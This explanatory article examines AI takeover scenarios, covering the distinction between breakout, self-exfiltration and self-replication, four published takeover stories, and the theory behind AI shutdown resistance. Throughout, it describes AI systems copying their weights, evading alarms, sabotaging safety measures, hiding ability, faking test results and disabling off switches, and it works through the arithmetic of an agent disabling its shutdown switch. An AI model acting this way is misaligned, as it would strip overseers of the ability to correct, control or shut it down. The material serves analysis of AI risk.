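# Doom scenarios in which a superintelligence spreads across the internet and covers the Earth in solar panels

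## The scenario step by step

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event after which an artificial intelligence, rather than any person or government, decides what happens on Earth. In one of the best-known versions, a superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds the best humans and human organisations at nearly all intellectual work) spreads across the internet before anyone can switch it off. It later covers the planet in solar panels and computers, leaving no room for people.

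CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* (2026) quotes a 1951 speech in which the British mathematician Alan Turing expected thinking machines to "outstrip our feeble powers" before long, and perhaps to take control. The worry returned to the news in September 2026. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down and warned that a swarm of AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, using software tools) might soon be able to seize computers across the internet. According to *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026), the harm he had in mind was a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller, doing billions of dollars of damage. His warning covers only the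 middle of the scenario, well before the solar panels.

### The story

A company trains an AI that is better at programming than anything before it, and has it design its successor. After a few rounds, the newest system outperforms the company's whole staff at research, planning, persuasion and computer security. During training it has also picked up goals that nobody chose. In some versions it wants high scores for their own sake, and in others something odder, but this hardly affects the plot. It behaves helpfully because people give helpful systems more to do.

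The system works out that its makers would retrain it or switch it off if they knew its goal, and that either would stop it from pursuing that goal. So it secretly copies itself to computers elsewhere. By the time somebody notices, there are copies in a dozen countries, and shutting down one leaves the rest running. The copies earn money, some of it honestly, and use it to rent more computers and hire people who think they work for an ordinary firm. They then buy robots, and later factories that make robots, chips and power stations, until they no longer need human workers to keep running.

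From then on the AI has no use for people. More computing serves its goals, and computing needs electricity, which requires sunlight and land, among other things. The AI covers the land people live on with solar panels and data centres, starting with farmland. People starve, or the AI kills them earlier because they might interfere.

A review of philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on the site Fourmilab briefly describes much the same scenario, with an AI whose mission is to make paper clips. The AI copies itself around the world overnight, manipulates financial markets to raise money and takes the planet apart for raw material.

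### Seven steps and what each assumes

Taken apart, the story has seven steps:

1. Someone builds a system far beyond human ability.
2. Its goals differ from what its makers intended.
3. It foresees that people may shut it down or retrain it, and acts to prevent that.
4. It copies itself to machines beyond its maker's control.
5. It gains money, helpers and hardware.
6. It no longer needs people to keep it running.
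7. It expands energy and computing until it has killed people or crowded them out.

Such a system can be built only if machine ability keeps rising past that of the best human organisations in nearly every field. An AI that could solve famous problems in mathematics but not manage a building site would be unable to cover the Earth in solar panels. Nobody can experiment on a machine that does not exist yet, so the evidence is indirect and includes test scores, their trend over time, and surveys of researchers.

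An AI is misaligned if it has goals or behaviour that its makers did not intend and would reject. Misalignment does not require malice, as ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) points out. People still disagree about what counts as misaligned. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on a test. The security researcher Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, that the agent had not gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." The blogger Scott Alexander, in *The Hugging Face Incident*, grants that the AI was in some sense following instructions but still calls it misaligned. They agree on the facts but disagree about whether an instruction includes its unspoken limits. The scenario assumes that such gaps between what makers intend and what an AI does will persist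 in far more capable systems, despite their makers' efforts to close them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. Experiments and incident records like these can show how present systems behave, but applying the findings to a superintelligence requires theory.

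A machine might resist shutdown because it cannot pursue any goal while switched off. This is an instance of instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals give reason to seek the same means, such as survival, money, computing power and energy. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) applies the claim to copying, arguing that a model would be more likely to finish its task if it had spare copies on as many computers as possible. Whether this reasoning is sound is a theoretical question, but experimenters can test whether actual models reason this way and act on it by staging a situation in which a model faces shutdown. The staging is also the weak point, since a model might behave differently when it believes the threat is real.

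To copy itself, the agent must reach the file that contains it, security must fail to stop it, and a suitable computer must be available to receive the copy. Trials on closed networks test an agent's skill at copying itself. Reports of real incidents show what gets past real defences, and hardware calculations give the number of places where a copy could run.

An escaped copy has to earn enough money to pay for its computing. *linkpost for jan leike on self exfiltration* excerpts a post in which Jan Leike, then a co-leader of the OpenAI team working on the control of superintelligence, imagined a fairly modest life for such a model. It finds "an economic niche that pays its own cloud computing bills", possibly a criminal one, and slowly falls behind newer models because it lacks the chips and skill to keep up. To take over, the AI would also need income that exceeds its costs, copies that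 spread faster than defenders remove them, and eventually a decisive advantage, meaning enough power over all rivals to get its way without their consent. The history of computer worms, botnets and fraud provides some evidence about the early steps, but the case for the later ones rests mostly on argument.

Chips wear out and electrical transformers fail, and at present people replace them. An AI that killed everyone too early would eventually stop running. The scenario therefore assumes industrial self-sufficiency, meaning that the AI can mine raw materials and make and maintain chips, power plants and robots without human labour. Engineering and economic calculations can put bounds on how long that would take, starting from the current state of robotics.

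The last step rests on two assumptions. The first is that growth becomes large enough to take the land, light or materials that people live on. Physicists can calculate whether this is possible, since they know how much sunlight reaches the Earth and how machines shed heat. The second is that an AI that could leave people a share chooses not to, which depends on its goals and on what it would have to give up to spare them.

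### Weights, chips and somewhere to run

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the model's output is good. Anyone with the finished file and enough hardware can run the model.

Suppose a model has a trillion weights of one byte each. The file is then one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive. Sending it over a connection of one gigabit per second would take a little over two hours.

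Running the model takes much more hardware than storing it. A language model produces text in small pieces, each a word or part of a word, and for every piece the computer has to do multiplications with a large share of the numbers in the file, or in some designs all of them. A home computer that read the entire file from its disk each time, at five gigabytes per second, would need more than three minutes per piece. Specialised AI chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), are much faster because they do thousands of multiplications at once and keep the weights in very fast memory beside the arithmetic circuits. One such chip holds a few hundred gigabytes at most, so even this imaginary model needs several of them, closely wired together. A school's office server could store a copy of the file but couldn't run it at a useful speed.

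*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) identifies two barriers for a rogue frontier model. It would have to take its weights with it or recreate them, and it might then need specialised infrastructure and far more hardware than a small model does. The computer scientist John Thickstun told Ortutay that today's smartest models need massive data centres just to run, and that very little computing infrastructure in the world could host them. In the same article, Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, describes an AI that gets onto a cloud provider's machines and either pays for the service or runs at the expense of customers who don't know it is there. Thickstun and Aguirre may agree on what a model needs to run, but how easily an AI could get it remains an open question between them.

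The model's location matters because, by the rule of thumb in Leike's excerpted post, a developer controls a model if it is running on the developer's servers. If it is running on someone else's servers, the developer depends on the owners, who may not answer. By then the developer probably can't recall the model, because copies are easy to make and hard to find.

### Breakout, self-exfiltration and self-replication

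News reports tend to use "escape" for three different events. In a breakout, an AI agent gains access outside the environment meant to confine it, while its weights stay on its developer's machines. In self-exfiltration, a model copies its own weights to machines its developer does not control. In self-replication, a model sets up working copies of itself on other machines, and those copies can do the same.

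The difference between the first two comes from how companies lay out their computers. A commenter on *but have the weights left the server*, a post written after the July 2026 attack, describes the usual arrangement. One server runs the model, another tracks the agent's task and passes messages back and forth, and a third executes the code that the agent writes. A breakout begins on the third server. The weights are on the first, which companies guard far more closely, partly because rivals would want the weights. So an agent can get into another firm's systems while its weights stay where they were. The post argues that OpenAI should have to prove that the weights did not leave.

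The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #78* carried the headline "Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic", but the events it recounts are breakouts followed by break-ins at other organisations. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes breaking out, breaking in and full escape. It says the first two had already happened by October 2026, while full escape and infiltration from the inside were still hypothetical but perhaps near.

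"Replication" is an even looser word. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark for self-replication, grades it on six levels. At the lowest level, a model copies files within its own folder. Higher up, it moves to a remote machine, and near the top it spreads across a network. A headline about an AI that "replicated itself" could refer to any of these.

Some kinds of replication don't involve copying the model's weights. In 2023 METR proposed a threat model called autonomous replication and adaptation, in which an agent acquires resources, makes copies of itself and adapts to obstacles. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) notes that METR did not require the model to steal its own weights. The agent could write a second agent, a fairly small program that uses the same model over the internet as any customer would. These copies cost little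 to make and need no special chips, but the developer can cut them off if it can tell them apart from ordinary customers.

### Why solar panels

The solar panels come from a passage by Bostrom, reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, in which people die of "habitat destruction" when an AI's construction projects cover the Earth's surface within days or weeks. The projects include solar panels, nuclear reactors, supercomputing facilities with cooling towers, and rocket launchers.

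Solar panels are only one possible example, but they make the competition easy to see. Nearly every large project needs energy, sunlight is an obvious source, and collecting it takes up land that people, crops and forests already use. In the story, people die because the AI is indifferent to them. An engineer who floods a valley for a reservoir drowns the field mice there without bearing them any grudge, and Bostrom's phrase puts people in the position of the mice. The scenario requires only that the AI's goals give people too little weight for it to leave some land and sunlight unused, whether or not it hates them.

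The Earth could end up looking similar without a misaligned AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, guessed on a podcast quoted by Daily Grail that "a lot of the world gets covered in data centers over time", then raised the idea of a structure around the Sun. Engineers take more seriously a version called a Dyson swarm, in which a vast number of solar collectors orbit the Sun and catch much of its light. In Altman's scenario, people build these things for their own purposes and can presumably stop.

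### Steps that can drop out

If all seven steps were necessary, the probability of the ending would be a product:

P(ending) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(step 7, given steps 1 to 6)

If each of the seven steps has an 80 per cent chance of happening given the steps before it, the whole scenario has about a 21 per cent chance. At 50 per cent each, the chance is less than 1 per cent. The probability falls quickly as steps are added, which is a common reason for doubting elaborate scenarios. But a system far beyond human ability in step 1 is more likely to manage the copying and the money-making, so multiplying seven separate guesses will usually give too low a figure.

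The product also covers only one possible route. An AI that people willingly put in charge can skip step 4. Its developer already runs many copies of it for customers, and a government that hands it the power grid and the factories also supplies the hardware. Such an AI may never have to resist a shutdown. Bostrom's takeover sequence leaves this open. In the summary in *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide, the AI prepares in secret, pretends to be nice and escapes human control only "if need be".

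Mixed cases are also possible. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control, mentions an authorised system that starts to acquire outside resources without permission, and it lists theft by people as one way a model could leave its developer's hands. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* treats people who deliberately release self-copying agents as a separate threat, in which the copying doesn't require an unintended goal. Each extra route adds to the total probability of the ending. However, a list of steps can make a scenario look more complete than it is, because anything left out is implicitly given a probability of one. This list omits rival AIs and defenders who use AI, either of which might stop the sequence partway.

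## What the published stories describe

Novelists put self-copying programs into computer networks well before most people had heard of the internet. In John Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* (1975), people write "tapeworms" that run loose in a continental data network. In Thomas Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a student writes a program to break into mainframe computers and loses track of it. The program spreads over telephone lines, becomes conscious and contacts him years later. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) turned this sort of plot into a philosophical argument. Toby Ord, another philosopher, gave a short version in *The Precipice* (2020), where an AI reaches the internet and hides thousands of backup copies on badly secured computers so that it can continue if somebody deletes the original.

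Bostrom and Ord wrote outlines. Four later stories fill in the plot, and some of them give file sizes, prices and dates. These details make the stories easier to check and show where their authors disagree.

### Clippy's week

The fullest account of an escape is *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, a 2022 short story by the essayist Gwern. A researcher at a fictional company starts a routine training run one evening and goes out to the bars. The model is small by the company's standards and falls under the reporting threshold of an international agreement. Around three in the morning, its ability jumps. Nobody is watching, and the jump would look like a normal fluctuation on the graphs anyway.

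The model's motive comes partly from its training text, which includes old web pages about an AI called Clippy that takes over the world to make paperclips. The model notices that its own circumstances resemble Clippy's and assigns a tiny probability to being Clippy. It also works out that a Clippy in charge of its own computers could set its reward (the score that training pushes it to maximise) as high as it liked. So it begins to act slightly more as Clippy would, takes this as further evidence that it is Clippy, and eventually convinces itself.

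The model breaks into a badly built website and copies its fifty terabytes of weights there. At one gigabit per second, this would take more than four and a half days. In the story it finishes before the researcher wakes up, which would need a connection perhaps twenty times faster. A large AI company would have one, but its alarms would also have to miss the traffic, as they do in the story.

Clippy can't tell whether anyone has noticed. A single shutdown would destroy it while only one copy exists, so it decides against hiding for years and moves fast. It exploits a flaw in a cryptocurrency, makes several hundred million dollars and rents computing power at fifty million dollars an hour. Then it finds an unknown flaw in a common operating system and spreads to about a billion machines.

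In Gwern's story, Clippy's rented machines are too poorly connected to train a new model, so it uses them for search, trying out a great many plans in parallel. Gwern borrows a rule of thumb from game-playing programs that ten times the computing power adds about 200 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. A player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four. A hundredfold increase in computing power gives a 400-point lead and a 91 per cent chance of winning, and a ten-thousandfold increase gives 800 points and 99 per cent. This arithmetic works for a game with fixed rules and one opponent, but it is much less clear whether it applies to finding software flaws, let alone to defeating humanity.

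By Thursday, a new training method that does decades of work in days has produced a successor that equals the best people at almost everything. Large parts of the internet shut down to stop Clippy from spreading. The shutdown ruins law-abiding companies but leaves most of Clippy's machines running. Microscopic self-copying machines then kill everyone, and the world's remaining missiles launch, apparently to carry the AI into space. The story ends with headings for one year, one decade and one century, with no text under them.

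Gwern describes the copying almost hour by hour but covers industrial self-sufficiency in about a clause, in which Clippy is already making its own hardware. The story gives no reason to believe that an AI could replace the world's chip factories within a month.

### A takeover from inside the company

*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) begins with models that can operate a computer. Their successor, U3, results from repeated rounds of self-improvement and automates its company's research. Some people worry about its goals and about reasoning they can no longer follow. But commercial and geopolitical competition is intense, and the company largely ignores their concerns.

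Once U3 is superintelligent, it secretly takes control of the company's infrastructure and sabotages the safety measures before spreading to rival nations and rogue networks. This order makes its escape easier to believe than Clippy's, because U3 already controls the systems that should raise the alarm.

In Clymer's story, U3 first prepares hidden industrial bases to use after the war and recruits human helpers. It then uses forged intelligence to start a war between major powers, and releases engineered diseases. Afterwards, U3 rebuilds faster than what is left of the world's governments. A few people survive in enclosures that U3 manages.

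### An AI that has no need to escape

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more readable. A single decision in the story leads either to the "slowdown" ending, in which people stay in control, or to the "race" ending, in which the AI takes over.

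Early in the story, the safety team at a fictional company, OpenBrain, finds that a model called Agent-2 might be able to survive on its own if it escaped, by breaking into servers and installing copies of itself. Agent-2 never escapes. Two generations later, researchers suspect that Agent-4 is misaligned, and a committee votes six to four to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4.

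Agent-5 could perhaps stage a coup at the end of 2027, but people might still manage to shut it down. Kokotajlo and Lifland write in their notes to the story that it waits because a few years' delay would lose it almost nothing compared with the resources of space. A failed coup could let people, who still have the nuclear weapons, stop it permanently. Agent-5 can be patient because its owners trust it, unlike Clippy, which hurries because it may be on the run.

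In "AI 2027", the superintelligence gains power by giving useful advice to the company, then to senior officials, then to the armed forces. America and China set up special economic zones where AI directs the building of factories, and investors put in trillions of dollars. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month. The American and Chinese AIs, both misaligned, then strike a bargain with each other to create a joint successor, Consensus-1, which both governments accept as a peace settlement.

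Solar panels appear in 2030, when the robot economy has run out of room. For about three months Consensus-1 builds around people, "tiling the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels". Then it decides they are too much of an obstacle and kills almost all of them with biological weapons. By 2035, rings of satellites surround the Sun.

The title of *AI 2027* has caused some confusion about dates. At publication, the authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Their medians, the years by which they thought it as likely as not, ran from 2028 to 2035. They moved this explanation into the foreword in November 2025. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, predicted that people would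 look back on the scenario as too fast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the authors' medians have since shifted later, toward 2030. The later dates delay the events of the scenario but do not change them.

### Sable

The last of the four stories fills the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. SuperSummary's study guide of the same title retells it chapter by chapter. A company called Galvanic sets its new model, Sable, to work on hard mathematics for sixteen hours on 200,000 GPUs. Sable reasons in vectors, which are long lists of numbers, instead of words, and it performs better when it runs on more machines. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the book's estimate that a person would need fourteen thousand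 years to get through the vectors from those sixteen hours if each were worth one English word.

Within an hour, Sable's thinking has drifted into a form that Galvanic's alarms do not detect. It has no internet access, but it knows that Galvanic will train it further on whatever reasoning solved the problems, so it solves some of them in a way that will strengthen certain habits of thought in later versions. It chooses not to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which was still an open problem when the book appeared, because a proof would attract attention.

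Days later, Galvanic releases the model to corporate customers. The copies on their networks start to work together and steal Sable's weights, an eight-terabyte file. Sable gets the use of 2,000 GPUs, a hundredth of what it had on the first night. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest it could do this by theft, fraud or blackmail.

Sable can't safely make itself smarter, because further training might change its goals. For some months it gathers money and helpers and sabotages rival AI projects. It can't reach some military projects, so it engineers a disease that must leave enough people alive to keep the data centres running. Only Sable's smaller sibling can design treatments quickly enough, so people give it every GPU they have. They also replace dead workers with robots. A tenth of humanity dies in six months. Three years after that first night, Sable understands its own workings well enough to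 redesign itself, and becomes superintelligent.

Solar collectors appear at the very end of the story. Self-copying factories build fusion reactors until waste heat becomes the limit on growth, and the oceans boil. Anyone still alive dies when solar collectors destroy the crops or a Dyson swarm blocks the sunlight. Yudkowsky and Soares think it more likely that the AI would have killed people deliberately by then.

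### The four side by side

| Story | How the AI gets free | Where it runs | How it acts in the physical world | What happens to people | What it builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gwern | Breaks out during training and copies its weights | A hijacked server, rented computers, then about a billion devices | Hijacked drones, then microscopic machines | All die | Its own computers, before it heads for space |
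| Clymer | Takes over its developer from inside | Its developer's systems, rival nations, rogue networks | War, disease, human recruits, hidden industry | Few survive, in enclosures | Industrial bases |
| *AI 2027* | People hand it power | Its developers' data centres | Robots and factories that people pay for, then biological weapons | Almost all die; the AI stores scans of their brains | Factories, solar panels, satellites around the Sun |
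| Sable | Customers run it, and it steals its weights | Customers' networks, 2,000 GPUs, later almost every GPU on Earth | Hired and deceived people, disease, androids | Many die of disease, the rest later | Fusion reactors, solar collectors, a Dyson swarm |

Where solar panels appear in the four stories, they either give the AI a reason to kill people by other means or kill the last survivors. Most people do not die from lack of land or sunlight in any of them. The popular image of panels slowly crowding everyone out is closer to Bostrom's "habitat destruction" than to any of these plots.

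The stories also differ on when the AI becomes superintelligent. Clippy escapes when it is only an excellent programmer, and Sable steals its own weights about three years before it becomes superintelligent. Tests of existing AI agents are fairly directly relevant to escapes like these, but much less relevant to U3 or Agent-5, which are already far more capable than people when they begin their takeovers.

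The four stories are not independent evidence, since their writers belong to one circle and their agreement may simply reflect what they have read. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, used to do research at MIRI. Gwern's reading list includes essays by Yudkowsky, and Clymer's story appeared on LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded. Inference Magazine's review, also titled *AI 2027*, suggests that one can read the scenario either as a forecast or as speculative fiction from the AI labs' own intellectual circle, and recommends both readings.

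Outside fiction, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in a filmed interview that he thought it "pretty likely" that solar panels and data centres would cover the entire surface of the Earth, a guess much like Sam Altman's. According to the Guardian's description of the film, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, the interviews took place between 2016 and 2019. Sutskever spoke of an avalanche of AI development, rather than an AI escaping, and of an AI that would treat people roughly as people treat animals when they build a road. He wanted countries to build AGI together, and he thought it very important to get its goals right.

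### What a story can prove

Each detail added to a story can lower its probability but never raise it, yet added details often make the story more convincing. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations, and that group gave a higher probability.

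The details that make these stories better also make them less likely. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that an AI takes over. If the AI steals its own weights in half of those cases, that leaves 10 per cent. If it funds itself through crime in half of those, that leaves 5 per cent. If a quarter of those cases involve an engineered disease, that leaves 1.25 per cent. If the AI becomes superintelligent only after the disease in half of those, the full story has about a 0.6 per cent chance of happening.

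The NESS (2026), a sceptics' blog, finds the basic elements of *AI 2027* "individually plausible" but the scenario as a whole unlikely.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept the point. In *Resources for Part II*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that the Sable story isn't a prediction and that any particular path becomes very unlikely after a few plausible-looking choices. They argue that many paths lead to the same outcome. In the example above, the Sable-like story accounts for one part in thirty-two of the 20 per cent, so showing that it won't happen has little effect on the rest. They compare the situation to playing chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any person. It's easy to predict that Stockfish will win, even though nobody can predict its moves.

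*Why did you pick this setup?*, also on the book's website, sketches other ways the story could begin. In one, progress stalls for years until somebody finds a better algorithm. In another, no breakthrough comes, and AI spreads through the economy, mostly without trouble, until on an ordinary day the systems could cut people out if they tried. Yudkowsky and Soares invite doubters to write an equally detailed story that ends well. In their experience, such stories make the AI either unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak.

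This is a good reply to complaints about details, but not to doubts about assumptions that every route shares. All thirty-two stories might need an AI with goals that nobody intended, and might also need people to be unable to stop it once it acts. If either assumption is false, all thirty-two fail. The chess comparison has the same limit, because it starts with a stronger player who is already trying to win. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book, and that the story only illustrates them.

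The conjunction problem also applies to optimists, whose forecasts depend on many things going right. In the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one participant argues that it is hard to be more than 90 per cent sure they all will, which leaves at least a 10 per cent chance of ruin. The philosopher William MacAskill answers that the book doesn't argue for a 10 per cent chance. He has a point, since the "everyone dies" in its title isn't qualified by a probability.

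Writers select stories for their power to convince, which is another reason that power is weak evidence. In *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they chose an especially slow and comprehensible version because a faster one would have felt less plausible, though they think real events could well move faster.

Stories are more useful when read as lists of claims to check. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario got many things wrong but correctly predicted chatbots, controls on chip exports and training runs costing a hundred million dollars. That is a respectable record on technology and policy, but nobody has a record of predicting takeovers. *AI 2027* bases its account of the period up to the end of 2026 largely on trends in computing power and test scores. It describes its forecasts for the period after that, which includes the whole takeover, as substantially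 more uncertain.

### Objections to the Sable story

Scott Alexander reviewed the book in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. He liked much of it but not the Sable chapters, and as a co-author of *AI 2027* he had a rival story to defend. His main complaint is that Sable can grow much smarter simply by running on more machines, which he calls a "deus ex machina". This technique moves the plot from the world he expects, where competing AIs improve over years, to the one Yudkowsky and Soares expect, where a single AI turns dangerous overnight. He says that if they think the technique is likely, they should argue for it, because it is where they disagree with everyone else.

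Alexander also finds the hacking and the disease needlessly dramatic. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are still answering critics from around 2005, who said nobody would be foolish enough to connect a dangerous AI to the internet or let it near a factory. Alexander expects investors to compete to build the factories.

AI in Context made a 40-minute video of the Sable story and removed the features that today's models lack. In the video, Sable reasons in ordinary text and runs as many separate copies. The makers say they didn't mean the changes as a criticism of the book, and that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough for a risky scenario. The changes answer the complaint about an invented technique, but they are a weaker answer to Alexander's broader doubt about whether one AI could go from harmless to dangerous too quickly for anyone to notice.

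The critic Clara Collier raises the same doubt in *More Was Possible*, where she complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never fully explain some of their book's premises. She later conceded, in a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, that her review had overstated the point about sudden progress. She still holds that the scenario makes sense only if there is a radical break between the first AGI and the systems before it. Yudkowsky and Soares include a gradual route among their alternatives, the one that ends on a Tuesday, but they give it only a few sentences. The race ending of *AI 2027* works out a gradual route more fully, and in that version the AI hardly needs to escape.

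### Assumptions in the academic literature

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined whether academic papers argue for what the stories assume. In September 2024, they searched two large databases of journal articles for work on AI and existential risk, which roughly means the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad. The search found 233 items. After removing duplicates and papers that didn't fit, they read 81 closely.

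In the papers they reviewed, Bareis and colleagues found bold claims with little support, including models of runaway growth and speculative calculations of tipping points. Many of the papers describe AI in human terms, and many tie the loss of control to consciousness or something like it. In one example, AI develops motives as it becomes aware of its own mortality. The papers contain little about infrastructure, the companies that own it, or what people and governments might do. Bareis and colleagues want researchers to spend less time on the worst imaginable outcome and more on the conditions it would require.

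The sample covered only peer-reviewed papers, so it included none of the four stories, and some of the criticism does not apply to them. Kokotajlo and Lifland say that their plot works whether or not the AI is sentient. Gwern jokes about the question, insisting for a paragraph that Clippy only fake-thinks and fake-plans, then adds that the deaths are real.

The criticism about what people might do is harder to answer. Each plot works only if the people who could stop the AI fail to do so at a particular moment. Galvanic releases Sable within days of an unusual overnight run, and U3's makers largely ignore the warnings about it. *AI 2027* is the most explicit, since a single changed vote would have tied the committee. In Gwern's story, a government lab's own powerful AI detects Clippy and tells its managers to push the big red button, but they run the AI again to make sure.

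## Theoretical arguments that an AI would resist shutdown and gather resources

In all four stories, the AI tries to stay switched on and get more computers, although nobody asked it to do either. The usual explanation is instrumental convergence, which philosophers and computer scientists have debated since around 2008. A few have proved theorems about it, but these describe ideal agents whose goals a mathematician chooses. Much of the disagreement is about how much it matters that a real AI gets its goals from training instead.

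### Omohundro's chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI with a harmless goal could still do harm. In a conference talk, which he later posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot that values only playing chess, and said it would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". The robot can't play if someone turns it off, so it has reason to prevent that. Extra computers would help it play more, so it also has reason to break into other machines, copy itself and take resources.

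He expected even an AI with inconsistent preferences to end up reasoning this way. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, wasting fuel. An AI that could rewrite its own program would have reason to remove such inconsistencies. According to a theorem in economics, an agent without them behaves as if it assigned each outcome a number, called its utility, and chose the action with the highest expected utility (the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities).

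Bostrom (2012) is more cautious about a similar step in *The Superintelligent Will*, where he argues that an agent with inconsistent beliefs may gain little from making them consistent if it doesn't expect anyone to exploit the inconsistency.

Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and said they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so an AI could still accept shutdown if its designers counteracted them. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he recalled that his nine-year-old nephew easily followed the argument, while some audience members stood up, red in the face, to dispute it.

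### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. An AI could be superb at all of these and care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allows that some moral truths might motivate any fully rational being, but an AI could still plan brilliantly without whatever faculty is needed to grasp them.

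This is a claim about what is possible. It means that a sufficiently clever machine is not bound to become kind, but it is not an estimate of how likely anyone is to build a sand counter. Bostrom did think a simple goal like that would be easier to build than human-like values, though he was writing in 2012, before companies began training models on enormous amounts of human writing.

Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that five things would help with a wide range of final goals: survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. An AI with a reliable copy elsewhere can lose any particular machine without much damage to its plans, so it has reason to protect the continued existence of something with its goals. Because retraining could change those goals, a developer's plan to retrain an AI could give it as much reason to resist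 as a plan to delete it.

Bostrom's boldest claim is that an extremely wide range of goals would lead a superintelligence to gather resources without limit, provided it has no serious rivals and can build self-copying spacecraft. After building the first one, it would need almost no more of its own resources to reach each further star system. An agent without such technology, or with competitors as strong as itself, may find that expansion isn't worth the resources it takes. A newly escaped model renting computers by the hour would be in that position.

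### Shutdown in numbers

Suppose an agent's utility is the number of tasks it finishes. It has 100 tasks waiting, and there is a 50 per cent chance that people will switch it off before it starts. It can leave the off switch alone or spend five tasks' worth of time disabling it.

Leave the switch alone: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 tasks

Disable the switch: 100 − 5 = 95 tasks

The agent places no value on being alive and none on defying anyone. It disables the switch because it expects to finish 45 more tasks that way. Small changes to the example can reverse the answer:

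| What changes | Leave the switch alone | Disable the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 95 |
| The chance of shutdown is only 2 per cent | 98 | 95 |
| Disabling works 30 per cent of the time, and failure means certain shutdown | 50 | 28.5 |
| The agent counts tasks that anyone finishes, and its replacement would finish 120 | 110 | 95 |
| The agent counts defying its operators as a loss of 60 tasks | 50 | 35 |

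Agent-5 in *AI 2027* behaves like the agent in the row with the 30 per cent success rate, cooperating while a coup might fail. An agent like this would look obedient in every test until it became strong enough to win. In the last two rows, the agent accepts shutdown because of what it values, no matter how strong it is. The argument therefore depends on how many goals resemble the one in the top row, and on whether training tends to produce them.

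### What Turner and colleagues proved

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) is the best-known attempt to count such goals. It uses a standard model called a Markov decision process. The world has a finite number of states, each action moves the agent from one state to another, and each state carries a reward. The agent follows an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that no other rule can beat. Shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave.

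In a simple example, an agent can end up switched off, in room A or in room B, and it stays wherever it ends up. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Being switched off gets the highest reward in two of them, and in the other four the best policy avoids shutdown. If there are 999 rooms instead of two, and all the rewards differ, shutdown is best in only one in every thousand arrangements.

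The theorem generalises this count to every possible rearrangement of any set of rewards among the states. If one branch of the world contains a copy of everything on another branch, at least as many rearrangements favour the bigger branch as the smaller one. Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man, where a player who turns the wrong way meets a ghost and the game ends. Most reward functions make it better to stay alive, and the great majority of these have nothing to do with eating dots.

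The paper's result about shutdown applies to agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. How far ahead an agent looks matters a good deal. In its main example, where rewards are drawn at random, an agent that considers only the reward from its next step is as likely to enter the branch with fewer options as the one with more.

They also define power. An agent's power in a given state is roughly how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

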